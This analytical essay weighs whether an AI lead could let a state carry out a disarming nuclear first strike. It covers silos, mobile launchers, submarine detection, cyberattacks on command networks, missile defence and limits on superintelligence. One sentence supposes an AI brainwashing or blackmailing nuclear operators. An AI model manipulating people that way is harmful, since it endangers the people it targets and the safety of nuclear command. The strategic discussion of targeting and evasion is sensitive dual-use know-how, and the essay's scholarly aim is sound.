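Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025), in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, a version of their Foreign Affairs article, examine the tasks a disarming strike would require and conclude that deterrence should hold. Fearon agrees, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. Govind Pimpale (2026), a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, disagrees. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that disarming strikes are physically possible but have so far cost too much, so a state with a large lead in AI might manage one by the mid-2030s.

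### Silos and accuracy

Scholars were debating disarming strikes well before they worried about AGI. In 2006 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The End of MAD?* that mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which neither side can escape retaliation, was ending because American forces had improved while Russia's had decayed. As Pimpale recounts in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, they modelled an American surprise attack on 799 fixed targets in Russia, including silos, airfields and the garrisons of mobile launchers. They calculated that the attack would take 2,890 warheads, because a silo needs more than one. They thought Russian leaders would need at least fifteen minutes to digest a warning and respond, by which time most of Russia's forces would be gone.

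Pimpale is sympathetic but says the model makes several optimistic assumptions. The model also describes Russia at a low point after the Soviet collapse, with its forces on low alert. The figure of 2,890 warheads is nearly twice the 1,550 that New START later let each side deploy. According to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*, Lieber and Press renewed their warning seventeen years later, with more emphasis on nuclear threats arising from conventional wars.

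In 2017 they examined how missile accuracy affects the death toll. A missile that lands within about 50 metres of a silo can destroy it with a 5-kiloton warhead, about a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. If it lands within 10 or 15 metres, 0.3 kilotons is enough. Several countries have shorter-range missiles accurate to 50 metres, but no intercontinental missile is that accurate yet. Pimpale expects AI to improve guidance, which is largely a matter of software. In a 1986 simulation of an attack on American silos with half-megaton warheads, fallout killed between 2.2 and 14.9 million people. Pimpale thinks very small warheads could reduce the toll to tens of thousands, and that the political effect could be large because leaders might find such an attack easier to contemplate.

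That estimate applies better to silos in sparsely populated areas than to a full disarming strike. In the 1986 simulation, attacks on bomber bases, which tend to be near cities, also caused 4.2 to 6.7 million immediate deaths. Smaller warheads would reduce this number too, but they work only if the attacker knows exactly where to aim. The attacker would still need large warheads to destroy a truck that might be anywhere in a valley.

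AI matters least for silos, because everyone already knows where they are. Governments protect silos by building many of them and by planning to launch on warning. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of US Military Strength* (2026), which argues for keeping American land-based missiles, says that an enemy would have to use a nearly prohibitive share of its best forces to attack the silo fields. On this argument, silos can be destroyed, and their main value is in using up an attacker's warheads. Launch on warning is not fully dependable, because missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in about ten minutes. Pimpale also suspects that leaders in Washington, Moscow and Beijing would all want to see at least one explosion before launching everything. An attacker could probably destroy many silos today without AI, so a second strike depends mainly on mobile weapons.

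Center for Global Security Research's *2025 Net Assessment Workshop Summary* (2026) describes Russia and China as adapting their forces so they can still retaliate despite better American precision weapons and missile defences, and finds that their leaders generally believe the balance is shifting in their favour. Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Impact on Strategic Stability* (2018) reported that some Western scholars and some Chinese strategists thought the United States might be able to destroy all of China's nuclear forces in a first strike. China's arsenal then grew from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2025, according to Pentagon figures that Pimpale cites.

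### Missiles on trucks

A mobile launcher survives because information about its position goes out of date. If a satellite saw the truck a time *t* ago and the truck can drive at speed *v*, it could now be anywhere within a distance *vt*, which is an area of up to π(*vt*)². At 40 kilometres an hour, a sighting that is 30 minutes old leaves about 1,250 square kilometres to search. A sighting that is 3 minutes old leaves about 12.5. (Real launchers mostly keep to roads, so the true areas are smaller.)

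AI looks very useful for finding mobile launchers. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures for training an algorithm. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy suggests that AI could shrink the area an attacker has to search, and then bombard, by orders of magnitude. Radar satellites also work at night and through cloud, when crews have traditionally preferred to move. Pimpale says these satellites now pass over a given region about every half hour, and that the United States plans to start launching a new group in 2028 to track moving vehicles.

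The countermeasures are very cheap. Wire mesh over a road blocks the radar, and cloth on top of the mesh blocks the cameras. Ukraine has already built mesh tunnels over roads to keep out drones. Launcher crews can also drive faster, and doubling their speed quadruples the area that must be searched. They can transmit less and send out dummy launchers, while their government feeds false information into channels that American intelligence monitors. In a crisis, the government could even attack the satellites, though this would be very provocative.

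Pimpale accepts most of this, estimates that a government could put up mesh and decoys within months, and concedes that many launchers would plausibly survive in fully protected tunnels. But Russia and China keep their launchers in garrisons in peacetime, where a surprise attack could hit them without sophisticated tracking. Pimpale adds that launchers confined to a few hundred miles of covered road would lose much of their appeal. Such a system would resemble the expensive shelter networks that the United States considered for its MX missile and abandoned in the 1980s.

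The point about surprise is a good one, but it is mostly an argument against leaving the trucks in their garages. A government that feared a surprise attack could keep some of them on the road every day, though this would lead to more accidents. It is harder to know when to start taking precautions. Winter-Levy points out that if one state's AI gets much better at reading images it already collects, its rivals may see nothing change and so won't know they need to cover their roads.

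### Submarines

Seawater blocks radar and nearly all other electromagnetic signals, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the ocean distorts it. Ships, waves and animals add background noise. Engineers have also spent decades making submarines quieter by insulating their machinery and redesigning their propellers. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently without detecting each other beforehand.

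Navies can also send out pulses of sound and listen for echoes, which works even on a silent submarine. But a submarine can generally hear the pulse from much farther away than the searcher can detect the echo, so it has time to leave.

Stefanick's *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025) gives the most careful public account of why submarines are so hard to detect. Sensors must distinguish submarines from noise, and a network searching a large area might make a million of these classifications an hour. If it mistakes noise for a submarine only once in 10,000 times, it will still report 100 submarines an hour that aren't there. Operators can reduce false alarms by making the network less sensitive, but it will then miss the faintest real signals, which come from the quietest submarines. Better algorithms improve this trade-off without removing it, and Stefanick doubts that they will make up for quieter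 submarines.

Submarines also move, sometimes into water that the searcher has just checked. In the standard model of random search, the chance of finding a submarine is 1 − e⁻ⁿ, where *n* is the search effort, measured in sweeps of the whole area. One sweep's worth gives a 63 per cent chance and three give 95 per cent, but 99.9 per cent takes about seven. An attacker must also track each submarine it finds until it has found the last one.

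AI's main contribution to finding submarines would be sensor fusion, which combines weak evidence from several kinds of sensor. A submarine's steel hull slightly distorts the earth's magnetic field. Its wake can disturb the surface in ways that radar satellites sometimes detect, and lasers can penetrate some distance into clear water. Underwater drones could also carry sensors and follow a submarine once it was found.

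In principle, sensor fusion can greatly reduce false alarms. If sonar and a magnetic sensor each mistake noise for a submarine once in 10,000 times, and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong only once in 100 million times. The network that reported 100 false alarms an hour would then report one about every four days.

Both sensors have to be close enough to the submarine at the same moment. The magnetic signal fades with the cube of distance, so it is a thousand times weaker at ten times the range. Ordinary instruments detect it only within a few hundred metres. Pimpale estimates that satellite lasers reach about 200 metres below the surface, and cloud and ice block them. Stefanick finds no public evidence that radar can reliably search the open ocean for slow, deep submarines.

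Decoys make submarines harder to find. A navy can play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker, and a decoy that also imitates the magnetic signal would fool acoustic and magnetic sensors together, undermining the benefit of combining them, which depends on their errors being independent. Drones have short endurance and can't communicate far without revealing themselves, so covering even part of an ocean would take an enormous number of them. A rival could also sabotage any sensors near its coast.

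American missile submarines patrol tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean, where an enemy would struggle even to begin a search. Russia and China have noisier submarines, which they keep in "bastions", areas near home that their own ships, aircraft and mines can protect. An American attacker would therefore know roughly where to look but would have to search in hostile waters. According to The Strategist's *China's deep difficulty* (2025), the United States still dominates undersea warfare and China's submarines will not catch up soon. But the US Navy had 50 nuclear attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 2022, down from 96 in 1985.

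Stefanick argues mainly that new sensors and drones are easier to install and maintain near home, where they protect a country's own submarines, than off a distant enemy's coast, where they threaten the enemy's. Stefanick therefore concludes that missile submarines are likely to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. This forecast assumes that both sides' technology improves at roughly the same pace. Pimpale's scenario does not make that assumption, so Stefanick's article is weaker evidence that submarines would remain reliable against a state with a huge AI lead than that they would in ordinary competition.

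The United States pulled ahead in tracking submarines during the Cold War. Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where American listening devices lay on the seabed. A commander of the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". The Soviet navy moved its patrols closer to home and built quieter boats. Winter-Levy thinks the American advantage was never enough for a disarming strike, but the episode does show that a navy can be slow to notice how exposed it is.

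Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient AI lead could build the necessary surveillance in two to four years, while a rival would need at least five to seven to build new submarines. This comparison overstates the attacker's advantage, because a navy can respond without new submarines by moving its patrols, slowing down or buying decoys. Governments could even move missile submarines from the sea to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, a suggestion Fearon credits to Andrew Lim in a footnote. Pimpale also admits that no detection method would be decisive alone, that manufacturing sensors at scale may be difficult to automate, and that much of the relevant data is secret.

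Shanahan warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI that could reliably locate submerged missile submarines might make a state less confident that it could retaliate. The United States has the quietest submarines, but it would lose the most from such a breakthrough because it keeps a larger share of its warheads at sea than Russia or China does.

### How sure would an attacker have to be?

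Suppose a rival has ten missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has the same chance of finding and destroying each one. Winter-Levy says a submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Many carry far fewer, but an attacker that missed just one submarine could face retaliation with up to that many.

| Chance of destroying each submarine | Chance of destroying all ten | Average number of surviving warheads |
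|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 100 |
| 99% | 90% | 20 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 2 |

The middle column gives the chance of destroying all ten submarines, which is the chance of destroying one raised to the tenth power (0.95¹⁰ is about 0.60). An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each submarine would therefore miss at least one about four times in ten, and a single surviving submarine could carry 200 warheads aimed at the attacker's cities.

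This calculation assumes that the ten outcomes are independent, which is rarely realistic because a breakthrough in detection that exposes one submarine would probably expose them all. Suppose the attacker is 95 per cent sure that a new method works, and that it either finds every submarine or none. The chance of destroying all ten rises from 60 to 95 per cent, but there is now a 5 per cent chance that all ten survive, with up to 2,000 warheads. Under independence, the chance of such a complete failure was about one in ten trillion. The average number of surviving warheads is still 100, because failures are less frequent but leave every submarine intact.

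People who expect a sudden AI breakthrough are right that multiplying ten separate probabilities exaggerates the difficulty. But shared causes of failure also limit how confident the attacker can be. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the rival has fooled the whole system with decoys, the attacker can't be more than 90 per cent sure of success, however precise the system's estimate for each submarine appears.

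The risk a leader will accept depends on the stakes. In the simple model of the nuclear auction, a state that would suffer damage 99 times as great as the value of the prize should accept at most a 1 per cent risk. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker needs 99.9 per cent confidence of disabling each of the ten submarines, even if the trucks and silos pose no risk. Pimpale would answer that only a handful of submarines are at sea in peacetime. With three at sea, the attacker needs about 99.7 per cent confidence for each, which is still extremely demanding. The attacker may also have to account for other countries' submarines. China, for example, would have to consider whether Britain and France would retaliate for an attack on the United States.

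Lalwani imagines telling a president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president might reasonably wonder whether the system was foolproof, especially as nobody could test the attack beforehand. Even a president who trusted the system might refuse to attack. Winter-Levy notes that the United States had a nuclear monopoly for some years after 1945 but didn't use it to attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders thought the public wouldn't tolerate such an attack.

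### The command network

An attacker that can't find every weapon might instead try to stop the order to fire. America's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) network has more than 150 systems. Some are already easy to destroy, but others would stay hard to destroy however capable the attacker's AI became. For example, China, Russia and the United States have bunkers about 700 metres down in solid rock, which are hard to destroy even when an attacker knows where they are. AI might help an attacker track command posts that move on land or in the air, or aim weapons at satellites, but both the sceptics and Pimpale think it would matter most in cyberattacks.

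The usual protection is an air gap, which means keeping a computer physically separate from outside networks. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, got across one, but Fearon thinks governments threatened by AGI would separate their systems more rigorously. Some orders still have to travel by radio, such as those to submarines. For these, Fearon would combine strong encryption with printed tables of random codes held only by the sender and receiver, and would be surprised if nobody could make such links impenetrable. This is an educated guess, and the people who run the network may be its most vulnerable part anyway. If an AI could brainwash or blackmail them, Fearon isn't sure what anyone could do, but also doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the world's five biggest problems.

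AI is already good at finding software flaws, and Pimpale cites Anthropic's Mythos model as an example. Even so, Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to hack an early-warning system outright, and expects cyberattacks to confuse or delay its operators instead. Defenders with the same kind of AI can find and repair their own flaws. Pimpale expects Russia to depend on freely available models several years behind the best, so it might find fewer of the flaws in its systems than an attacker does.

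A cyberattack on NC3 is also dangerous to prepare. The attacker would probably need to stay inside the network for a long time, and a state that discovered the intrusion could take it for the start of a nuclear attack.

Even a successful attack on nuclear command would probably cause only temporary disruption. The missiles would still exist, and engineers could restore the network or officers could find another way to send orders. Fearon concludes that the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before orders could get through again. Some states have also planned for losing contact with the capital. Britain has its letters to submarine captains, and Russia has Perimeter, also called Dead Hand. According to Pimpale, the available evidence suggests that Perimeter passes authority to officers in a bunker, who then decide whether to retaliate, though people often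 describe it as retaliating automatically.

An attacker could still benefit from delaying retaliation. Pimpale guesses that killing a country's leaders might delay a launch by about ten minutes, which could be long enough for warheads to reach the silos. The delay would do little against submarines, which would still have all their missiles after a day without contact. Pimpale thinks governments could protect their links to silos quite cheaply by burying more cables, and that attacking communications alone is unlikely to prevent retaliation if the defender has prepared.

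### Missile defence

Missile defences might stop a few missiles that survive the rest of the attack. They would have less than 30 minutes to detect the launch, predict the path of objects travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, and hit them. Pimpale counts 44 US interceptors and gives each a 55 per cent chance of success. If the United States fires four at every incoming warhead, it has about a 96 per cent chance of stopping each one, assuming the misses are independent. But it can then engage only 11 warheads, far fewer than one surviving submarine could launch, and its chance of stopping all 11 is about 63 per cent.

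AI could help predict trajectories, design lighter interceptors and distinguish warheads from decoys. Decoys are especially troublesome in space, where there is no air to slow a light balloon, so it can travel alongside a heavy warhead. But a machine-learning system needs examples of enemy decoys, which the enemy has strong reason to hide. Winter-Levy and Lalwani add that the enemy could stage misleading missile tests to corrupt the training data.

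Hypersonic missiles can change course in flight, and Fearon observes that if their turns are random, even a superintelligence could not predict them. Pimpale considers these weapons a manageable threat because they are heavy and a retaliating state would have few of them.

Even a perfect missile defense would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon. A state could release underwater drones near a port or smuggle small devices into the enemy's country in advance. Fearon suggests that nuclear devices could get through just as huge quantities of drugs do, and notes that Ukraine smuggled attack drones deep into Russia to strike its airfields. He is skeptical that AGI would detect every such attempt.

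These options show that a determined state could retaliate, but they would be an uncomfortable basis for deterrence. A smuggled bomb is much harder to guard than one on a submarine, and its discovery could start the war it was supposed to prevent. Pimpale also dismisses Poseidon as unproven and useful only against coasts.

In Pimpale's scenario, the shield only has to stop the warheads left after a first strike, perhaps a few dozen. Pimpale does not expect any shield to stop an intact Russian or Chinese arsenal. The better the shield is, the more mistakes the attacker can make in the rest of the attack. The essay proposes about 100,000 interceptors in orbit for around $20 billion, or roughly $200,000 each. The total is about a ninth of the lower official estimate for Golden Dome, and it depends on AI making weapons vastly cheaper to develop and build. Pimpale allows three to five years for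 construction, and nobody could hide such a project, so a rival would see it and react before it was finished.

### Partial success

Pimpale's argument is strongest when it combines several methods of attack. A surprise attack would catch the missile trucks in their garages, cyberattacks would delay launches from silos, sensors would find most of the submarines, and interceptors would stop the missiles that were still launched. None of these has to be perfect, but they all have to work on the same day, and some of them conflict. The attacker needs secrecy to achieve surprise, but it can't secretly put 100,000 interceptors in orbit, and a rival that saw them going up would have good reason to disperse its trucks and send more submarines to sea. Pimpale also calls coordination by far the biggest uncertainty, because several military services would need months of preparation and one leak could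 put the target on alert.

A strike that fell short of disarming a rival could still matter. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy says nuclear experts have disagreed about this for decades. Most academics think that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve nothing useful, because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. The opposing view, called damage limitation, has long been American policy and holds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On that view, AI that improved a first strike without perfecting it would make American threats more credible, because the United States would have less to lose by carrying them out.

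The nuclear auction supports this up to a point, since a state that expects less damage should accept more risk. Fearon agrees that AGI might reduce the damage an attacker expects, but thinks the weaker side would respond by making its forces harder to destroy, at some cost and danger to everybody. Even then, Fearon considers a premeditated first strike unlikely. A first strike would be more likely in a severe crisis, when each side feared that the other was about to launch and a somewhat better chance of success could tempt a leader to go first.

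## What could even a superintelligence not do?

Decoys, quiet submarines and mesh-covered roads would hinder an attacker using any AI that people can foresee, but someone can always reply that a superintelligence would find a way around them. Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, calls this style of argument "AGI Calvinball", after the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. Whenever one person in the debate proposes a countermeasure, another imagines a new power for the AI that defeats it.

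Fearon objects that if analysts may assume any capability that physics permits, they can imagine infinitely many dire threats and no protection against them. The only rational policy would then be to destroy all work on AGI everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build it first would make little sense, since nobody could trust even their own government with such powers. This unwelcome conclusion doesn't prove the assumption false, but it is a good reason to look for limits that hold however intelligent the machine is. Edward Geist and Alvin Moon made a start in their 2025 RAND working paper, *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*. Fearon notes that the paper considers constraints from computational complexity and the laws of physics.

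### Physics, dice and missing facts

Physical law is the firmest of the limits Fearon lists, and probably the least useful. It rules out faster-than-light travel but not finding a submarine, which disturbs the water around it whenever it moves.

Randomness gives a defender more protection. Fearon imagines a general who chooses between lines of attack by tossing coins in private. An AI could in principle predict a toss from the coin's exact motion, but it doesn't have that information. Suppose that ten missile crews each have 20 shelters and pick one by rolling dice. An attacker's chance of guessing all ten is one in 20¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion, however intelligent the attacker is. But the dice protect the crews only from prediction, and the attacker could still watch the missile trucks drive into the shelters or bomb all 200. Fearon also grants that the general's choice may stay secret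 only until the order goes out.

Randomness can protect launch orders too. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater imagine an AI eavesdropper whose powers keep growing. Their last defence is the one-time pad, a truly random key that is as long as the message and that the two sides use only once. Without the key, the intercepted text fits every message of that length equally well, so a bigger computer doesn't help. Most other encryption is safe only as long as some mathematical problem stays hard to solve.

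An attacker may also lack the facts it needs. A research plan in the Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* (2021) treats the hunt for mobile missiles as a contest over the attacker's uncertainty. If a truck is equally likely to be on any of 64 stretches of road, six satellite passes in quick succession, each ruling out half of the remaining stretches, would find it. But the truck moves between passes, so the uncertainty grows back. The data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, implies that no processing of the images can yield more information about the truck's position than they already contain. Human analysts may be missing most of that information, however, so a superintelligence could still learn more from the same images.

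Complexity similarly limits forecasting. Fearon doubts that any AI could predict whether the United States and China will fight a war in 2028, because the outcome depends on too many interactions that nobody can observe. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, measuring the starting point a million times more precisely extends the useful forecast by only about 20 days. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that individual neurons can behave chaotically, though how unpredictable that makes a whole person is an open question.

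A nuclear attacker would badly want to know what a few people will do in the minutes after its missiles appear on their screens, though it wouldn't need to predict the course of world politics. In an NPR interview carried by the radio station KBIA as *A new book asks if AI can cause the kinds of nuclear disasters...* (2023), Geist says that some nuclear wars are winnable, but only against an adversary who lets you win. His example is a president who mistakes a real attack for a false alarm and doesn't retaliate until it is too late. AI-made deception might make that mistake more likely, but the attacker still couldn't count on it.

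### An attack nobody can rehearse

A national air traffic system is complex, but it runs every day, so engineers know how often it fails. Fearon contrasts it with a disarming strike, which would happen once, against an opponent who has never faced one, and would depend on thousands of uncertain steps. To be 95 per cent confident that a system works at least 99 times in 100, an engineer needs about 300 trials in a row without a failure, but no one can run even one full trial of an attack on another country's whole arsenal.

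The attacker can test the parts and simulate the rest, an approach that has worked before. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima used a design that nobody had exploded before, and since 1992 the United States has checked its warheads with computer models and small experiments instead of nuclear explosions. So Persuasion's *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* goes too far in claiming that no amount of superintelligence could simulate how objects behave in the material world. But the Hiroshima bomb had a very simple mechanism, and the warhead models draw on more than a thousand earlier test explosions. Nobody has comparable data on how Russian crews, decoys and radio operators would behave under attack, and Russia works hard to prevent anyone from getting it. An AGI might well produce better simulations, but Fearon worries that it would be very hard to tell whether they were better or just misleading.

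The defender has an easier task than the attacker. Lin (2025), in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, points out that a state knows its own forces, so it can stage mock attacks on them and see which countermeasures work, while the attacker has to plan without knowing how the defender will respond.

Cyberwarfare adds to the doubt, because commanders cannot be sure whether a malfunction is an internal fault or an enemy attack. Fearon thinks this could be "a mild force for peace" if both sides are about equally affected. A state with a big lead in AI might clear intruders from its own networks while disrupting its rival's, but Fearon doesn't know whether that is realistic.

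### Geist's argument about tracking

Geist argues more boldly in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that computer science itself stands in the way of a disarming strike. The book is partly a reply to people such as Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms control negotiator, who fear that sensors everywhere and AI to analyse their data will expose mobile missiles and submarines. Generals have long looked forward to this. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force said that in the first quarter of the 21st century, which has now ended, it would become possible to find and target anything that moves on the surface of the earth.

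Lin, who reviewed the book, finds two reasons in it why more data won't deliver this. One is that the data may be wrong, for example because a sensor is faulty or a report is enemy disinformation. To decide what to ignore, an analyst needs a theory of which sources to trust, but any data used to build that theory may also be unreliable. In the NPR interview on KBIA, Geist said that nobody can "make up for knowledge you don't have just by buying a bigger computer".

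The other reason is computational. Software that follows several targets at once has to cope with clutter, missed detections and doubt about which object produced which measurement, as *Track Coalescence and Repulsion in Multitarget Tracking* (2023) explains. A small example shows how quickly the possibilities multiply:

1. A satellite passes over three identical missile trucks and records three blips, A, B and C.
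2. On the next pass it records three more, 1, 2 and 3. A could have become any of the three, B either of the remaining two, and C must be the last. That makes 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible matches.
3. Now suppose the satellite sometimes misses a truck and sometimes records a decoy. Any blip on either list may have no partner, and the number of possible matches rises to 34.
4. Each further pass multiplies the possibilities again. Even without misses or decoys, ten passes allow 6⁹ histories, or about ten million.

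| Trucks | Two passes, no errors | Two passes, with misses and decoys | Ten passes, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 34 | 10 million |
| 5 | 120 | 1,546 | 5 × 10¹⁸ |
| 10 | 3.6 million | 235 million | 10⁵⁹ |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 10¹⁶⁵ |

Extra sensors rule out some histories, but they also give the software more data to reconcile, and the defender can add false blips on purpose. Another review, Insight Turkey's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes what Geist calls "fog-of-war machines", which would combine faked radio signals, doctored images and physical objects designed to fool image-recognition software. They are meant to leave the enemy with several reasonable readings of the same data and no way to choose between them. On this view, the AI methods that might find a submarine are also the best tools for hiding one.

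Fearon extends the argument to missile defence, expecting that enough manoeuvring missiles and decoys would soon make the defender's tracking problem impossible to compute.

### Large numbers and hard problems

A huge number of possibilities doesn't by itself make a problem hard. Algorithms from the 1950s find the best match between two lists of *n* blips in roughly *n*³ steps. For 20 trucks that is about 8,000 steps, though there are more than 10¹⁸ possible matches. If the software could score each leg of a journey separately, matching blips across ten passes would be no harder than solving nine small matching problems.

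The difficulty starts with three lists, when the software has to score whole journeys. A heavy truck may plausibly drive from A to 1, or from 1 to some third blip, but doing both might require it to reverse direction at full speed. Choices then depend on one another, and the exact problem becomes NP-hard. This means that a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems whose answers are easy to check. "Fast" here means that the number of steps grows no quicker than a fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP.

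Even if the conjecture is true, it concerns the worst cases. Lin accepts that many battlefields may be much easier. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, argues that complexity theory has no practical bearing on what AI can do, because its results mostly describe how fully general methods perform as problems grow without limit. Geography alone can remove most of the difficulty. A truck that averages 40 kilometres an hour can get at most 20 kilometres away between half-hourly satellite passes. If the three trucks start more than 40 kilometres apart, only one of the six matches is physically possible.

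Good approximate answers also take little computation. *m-Best S-D Assignment Algorithm with Application to Multitarget Tracking* (Popp, Pattipati and Bar-Shalom, 2017) describes a method for three or more lists whose running time grows in proportion to the number of lists, the number of refinement rounds and *n*³, where *n* is the number of blips in each list. Ignoring constant factors, ten lists of 20 blips with 100 rounds take about eight million steps, which is little work for a laptop. The method suits synchronised sensors or slow-moving targets, such as a missile submarine on patrol.

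But a nearly perfect answer may not be good enough here. The software measures how well a set of tracks fits the data overall, and a set with an excellent score can still put one truck in the wrong valley. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that even approximating probabilities to a guaranteed accuracy is NP-hard in general. Lin adds that approximate methods rely on simplifying assumptions, and in war an enemy would try to make those assumptions false.

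Geist's supporters could also say that the defender gets to choose the case, and will choose a hard one. That is partly right, since a government can always add decoys. But reliably hard problems are surprisingly difficult to produce. Cryptographers have worked on this for decades, and a government has less freedom than they do because its trucks must stay on roads.

A more basic objection is that the attacker doesn't need to match every blip to the right truck. If the software confuses truck A with truck B but has both locations right, the missiles hit both anyway. The history of each blip matters mainly for telling launchers from decoys and for guessing where a missing truck has gone, and an attacker with enough warheads can shoot at the decoys too. In the surprise peacetime attack that Pimpale considers most feasible, the trucks are in their garrisons and only a handful of submarines are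 at sea, so there is little to match and the problem is detecting the submarines at all. Geist's computational argument therefore applies best to a defender who is already on alert, with many launchers on the road and many decoys among them. In a surprise attack, the defender is protected more by the attacker's lack of information than by the difficulty of the computation.

### Which unproved assumption the argument needs

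According to Fearon, Geist claims that results in theoretical computer science make it certain that no AGI could solve the sensor problems of a disarming strike. "Certain" is too strong, because the results depend on a condition that neither Fearon nor Lin names. The claim that exact tracking has no fast general solution requires only that P ≠ NP. In October 2026 AI refuted a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), but this does not affect the claim about tracking.

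That hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that researchers use as a benchmark for hard problems, grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI released its AI's refutation on 26 October, and The New York Times reported it in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). Fortnow notes that the refutation came with a computer-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic (2026) posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input. P versus NP is still open, because the time needed can grow more slowly than exponentially and still outgrow every fixed power of the number of variables.

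The refutation does weaken Lin's claim that even a little more data raises the need for computing power faster than anyone can supply it. Suppose a tracking problem with *n* targets takes 2ⁿ steps. Doubling the computer's power then lets an attacker who could track 100 targets track 101. If the problem takes only 2^√*n* steps (a formula chosen for illustration), the same doubling lets the attacker track 121, and the gains get bigger as *n* rises. Large problems would still be out of reach, since 10,000 targets would need about 10³⁰ steps. But nobody can now use the hypothesis to show that the need for computing power must grow faster than the supply. The refutation also doesn't by itself improve tracking, because a faster method for 3-SAT helps only if someone can translate the tracking problem into 3-SAT without making it much larger.

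The arguments from private randomness, missing information and untestability don't depend on any of this. One-time pads would stay secure even if P equalled NP, whereas much ordinary encryption might not. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is also a reason for caution about relying on P ≠ NP. Many proofs that other problems are hard assumed the hypothesis, so they no longer establish that those problems are hard. P ≠ NP is much better supported, but a navy that expects its submarines to patrol into the 2060s would be unwise to rely on an unproved conjecture for their safety.

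### Doubt and the decision to attack

All these limits show at most that an attacker can't be sure of success. A leader might still attack. Fearon thinks a premeditated strike is unlikely, but he calls this a guess. He adds that strategists have argued since the nuclear age began about how much to fear reckless leaders.

How certain a leader must be that a first strike will work depends heavily on the risk of waiting. Let *s* be the chance that a first strike disarms the rival, and *q* the chance that the rival will attack if the leader waits. Assume that any nuclear attack that gets through does the same damage. Striking first brings that damage with probability 1 − *s*, and waiting brings it with probability *q*, so a leader who cares only about avoiding this damage will strike if *s* is greater than 1 − *q*. In a calm year, when *q* might be 1 per cent, the strike must be more than 99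 per cent reliable. In a crisis in which the leader puts *q* at 40 per cent, it need only be more than 60 per cent reliable. If retaliation by the rival's surviving weapons would do only half as much damage as the rival's own first strike, the threshold in that crisis drops to 20 per cent.

The inability to test an attack strongly restrains leaders in peacetime, but much less in a crisis. Leaders have gambled on poor odds when waiting looked worse. In 1941 Japan attacked the United States, which had many times its industrial capacity, even though several of the men who made the decision doubted that Japan could win a long war. They already knew that victory was uncertain. The comparison with nuclear deterrence is limited, however, because the United States could not have destroyed Tokyo within an hour in 1941.

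## Could AI-driven weapons development outrun a rival's countermeasures?

Most defences against a disarming strike take time, because governments have to notice the threat, pay for decoys and change where their submarines patrol. Sceptics assume that a threatened state will have that time. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy says the problem comes down to how fast one state turns AI progress into a military advantage and how fast its rivals adapt. If the first state moves faster, its rivals face a window of vulnerability, even if they could eventually protect every part of their arsenals.

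*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, argues that deterrence survived the Cold War partly because technology advanced slowly. If the United States had acquired modern intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines, both countries would have been tempted to strike first: the United States before the Soviet Union caught up, and the Soviet Union before the missiles were ready. The post predicts that AI will produce technological jumps of this size.

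### The price of a shield

Pimpale gives the most detailed account of how that could happen. It is mostly an argument about money:

1. By the mid-2030s, AI does most of the intellectual labour in aerospace, including design, systems integration, compliance paperwork and project management.
2. Military hardware then costs the state with the best AI about a tenth as much to develop and build. Its rival's costs stay the same.
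3. The leading state can afford satellites, underwater drones and interceptors on a scale that nobody could pay for before.
4. Whatever the rival adds to its arsenal costs more than the leader spends to cancel it, so the rival falls further behind each year.

Pimpale's argument assumes AI that automates routine office work and most programming, runs around the clock and transfers knowledge between copies. It does not require superintelligence or better robots. Pimpale expected AI to complete multi-day software tasks in the early 2030s, which now looks cautious given what the strongest models can already do in 2026. Automated hardware design is further off, and Pimpale calls it more speculative.

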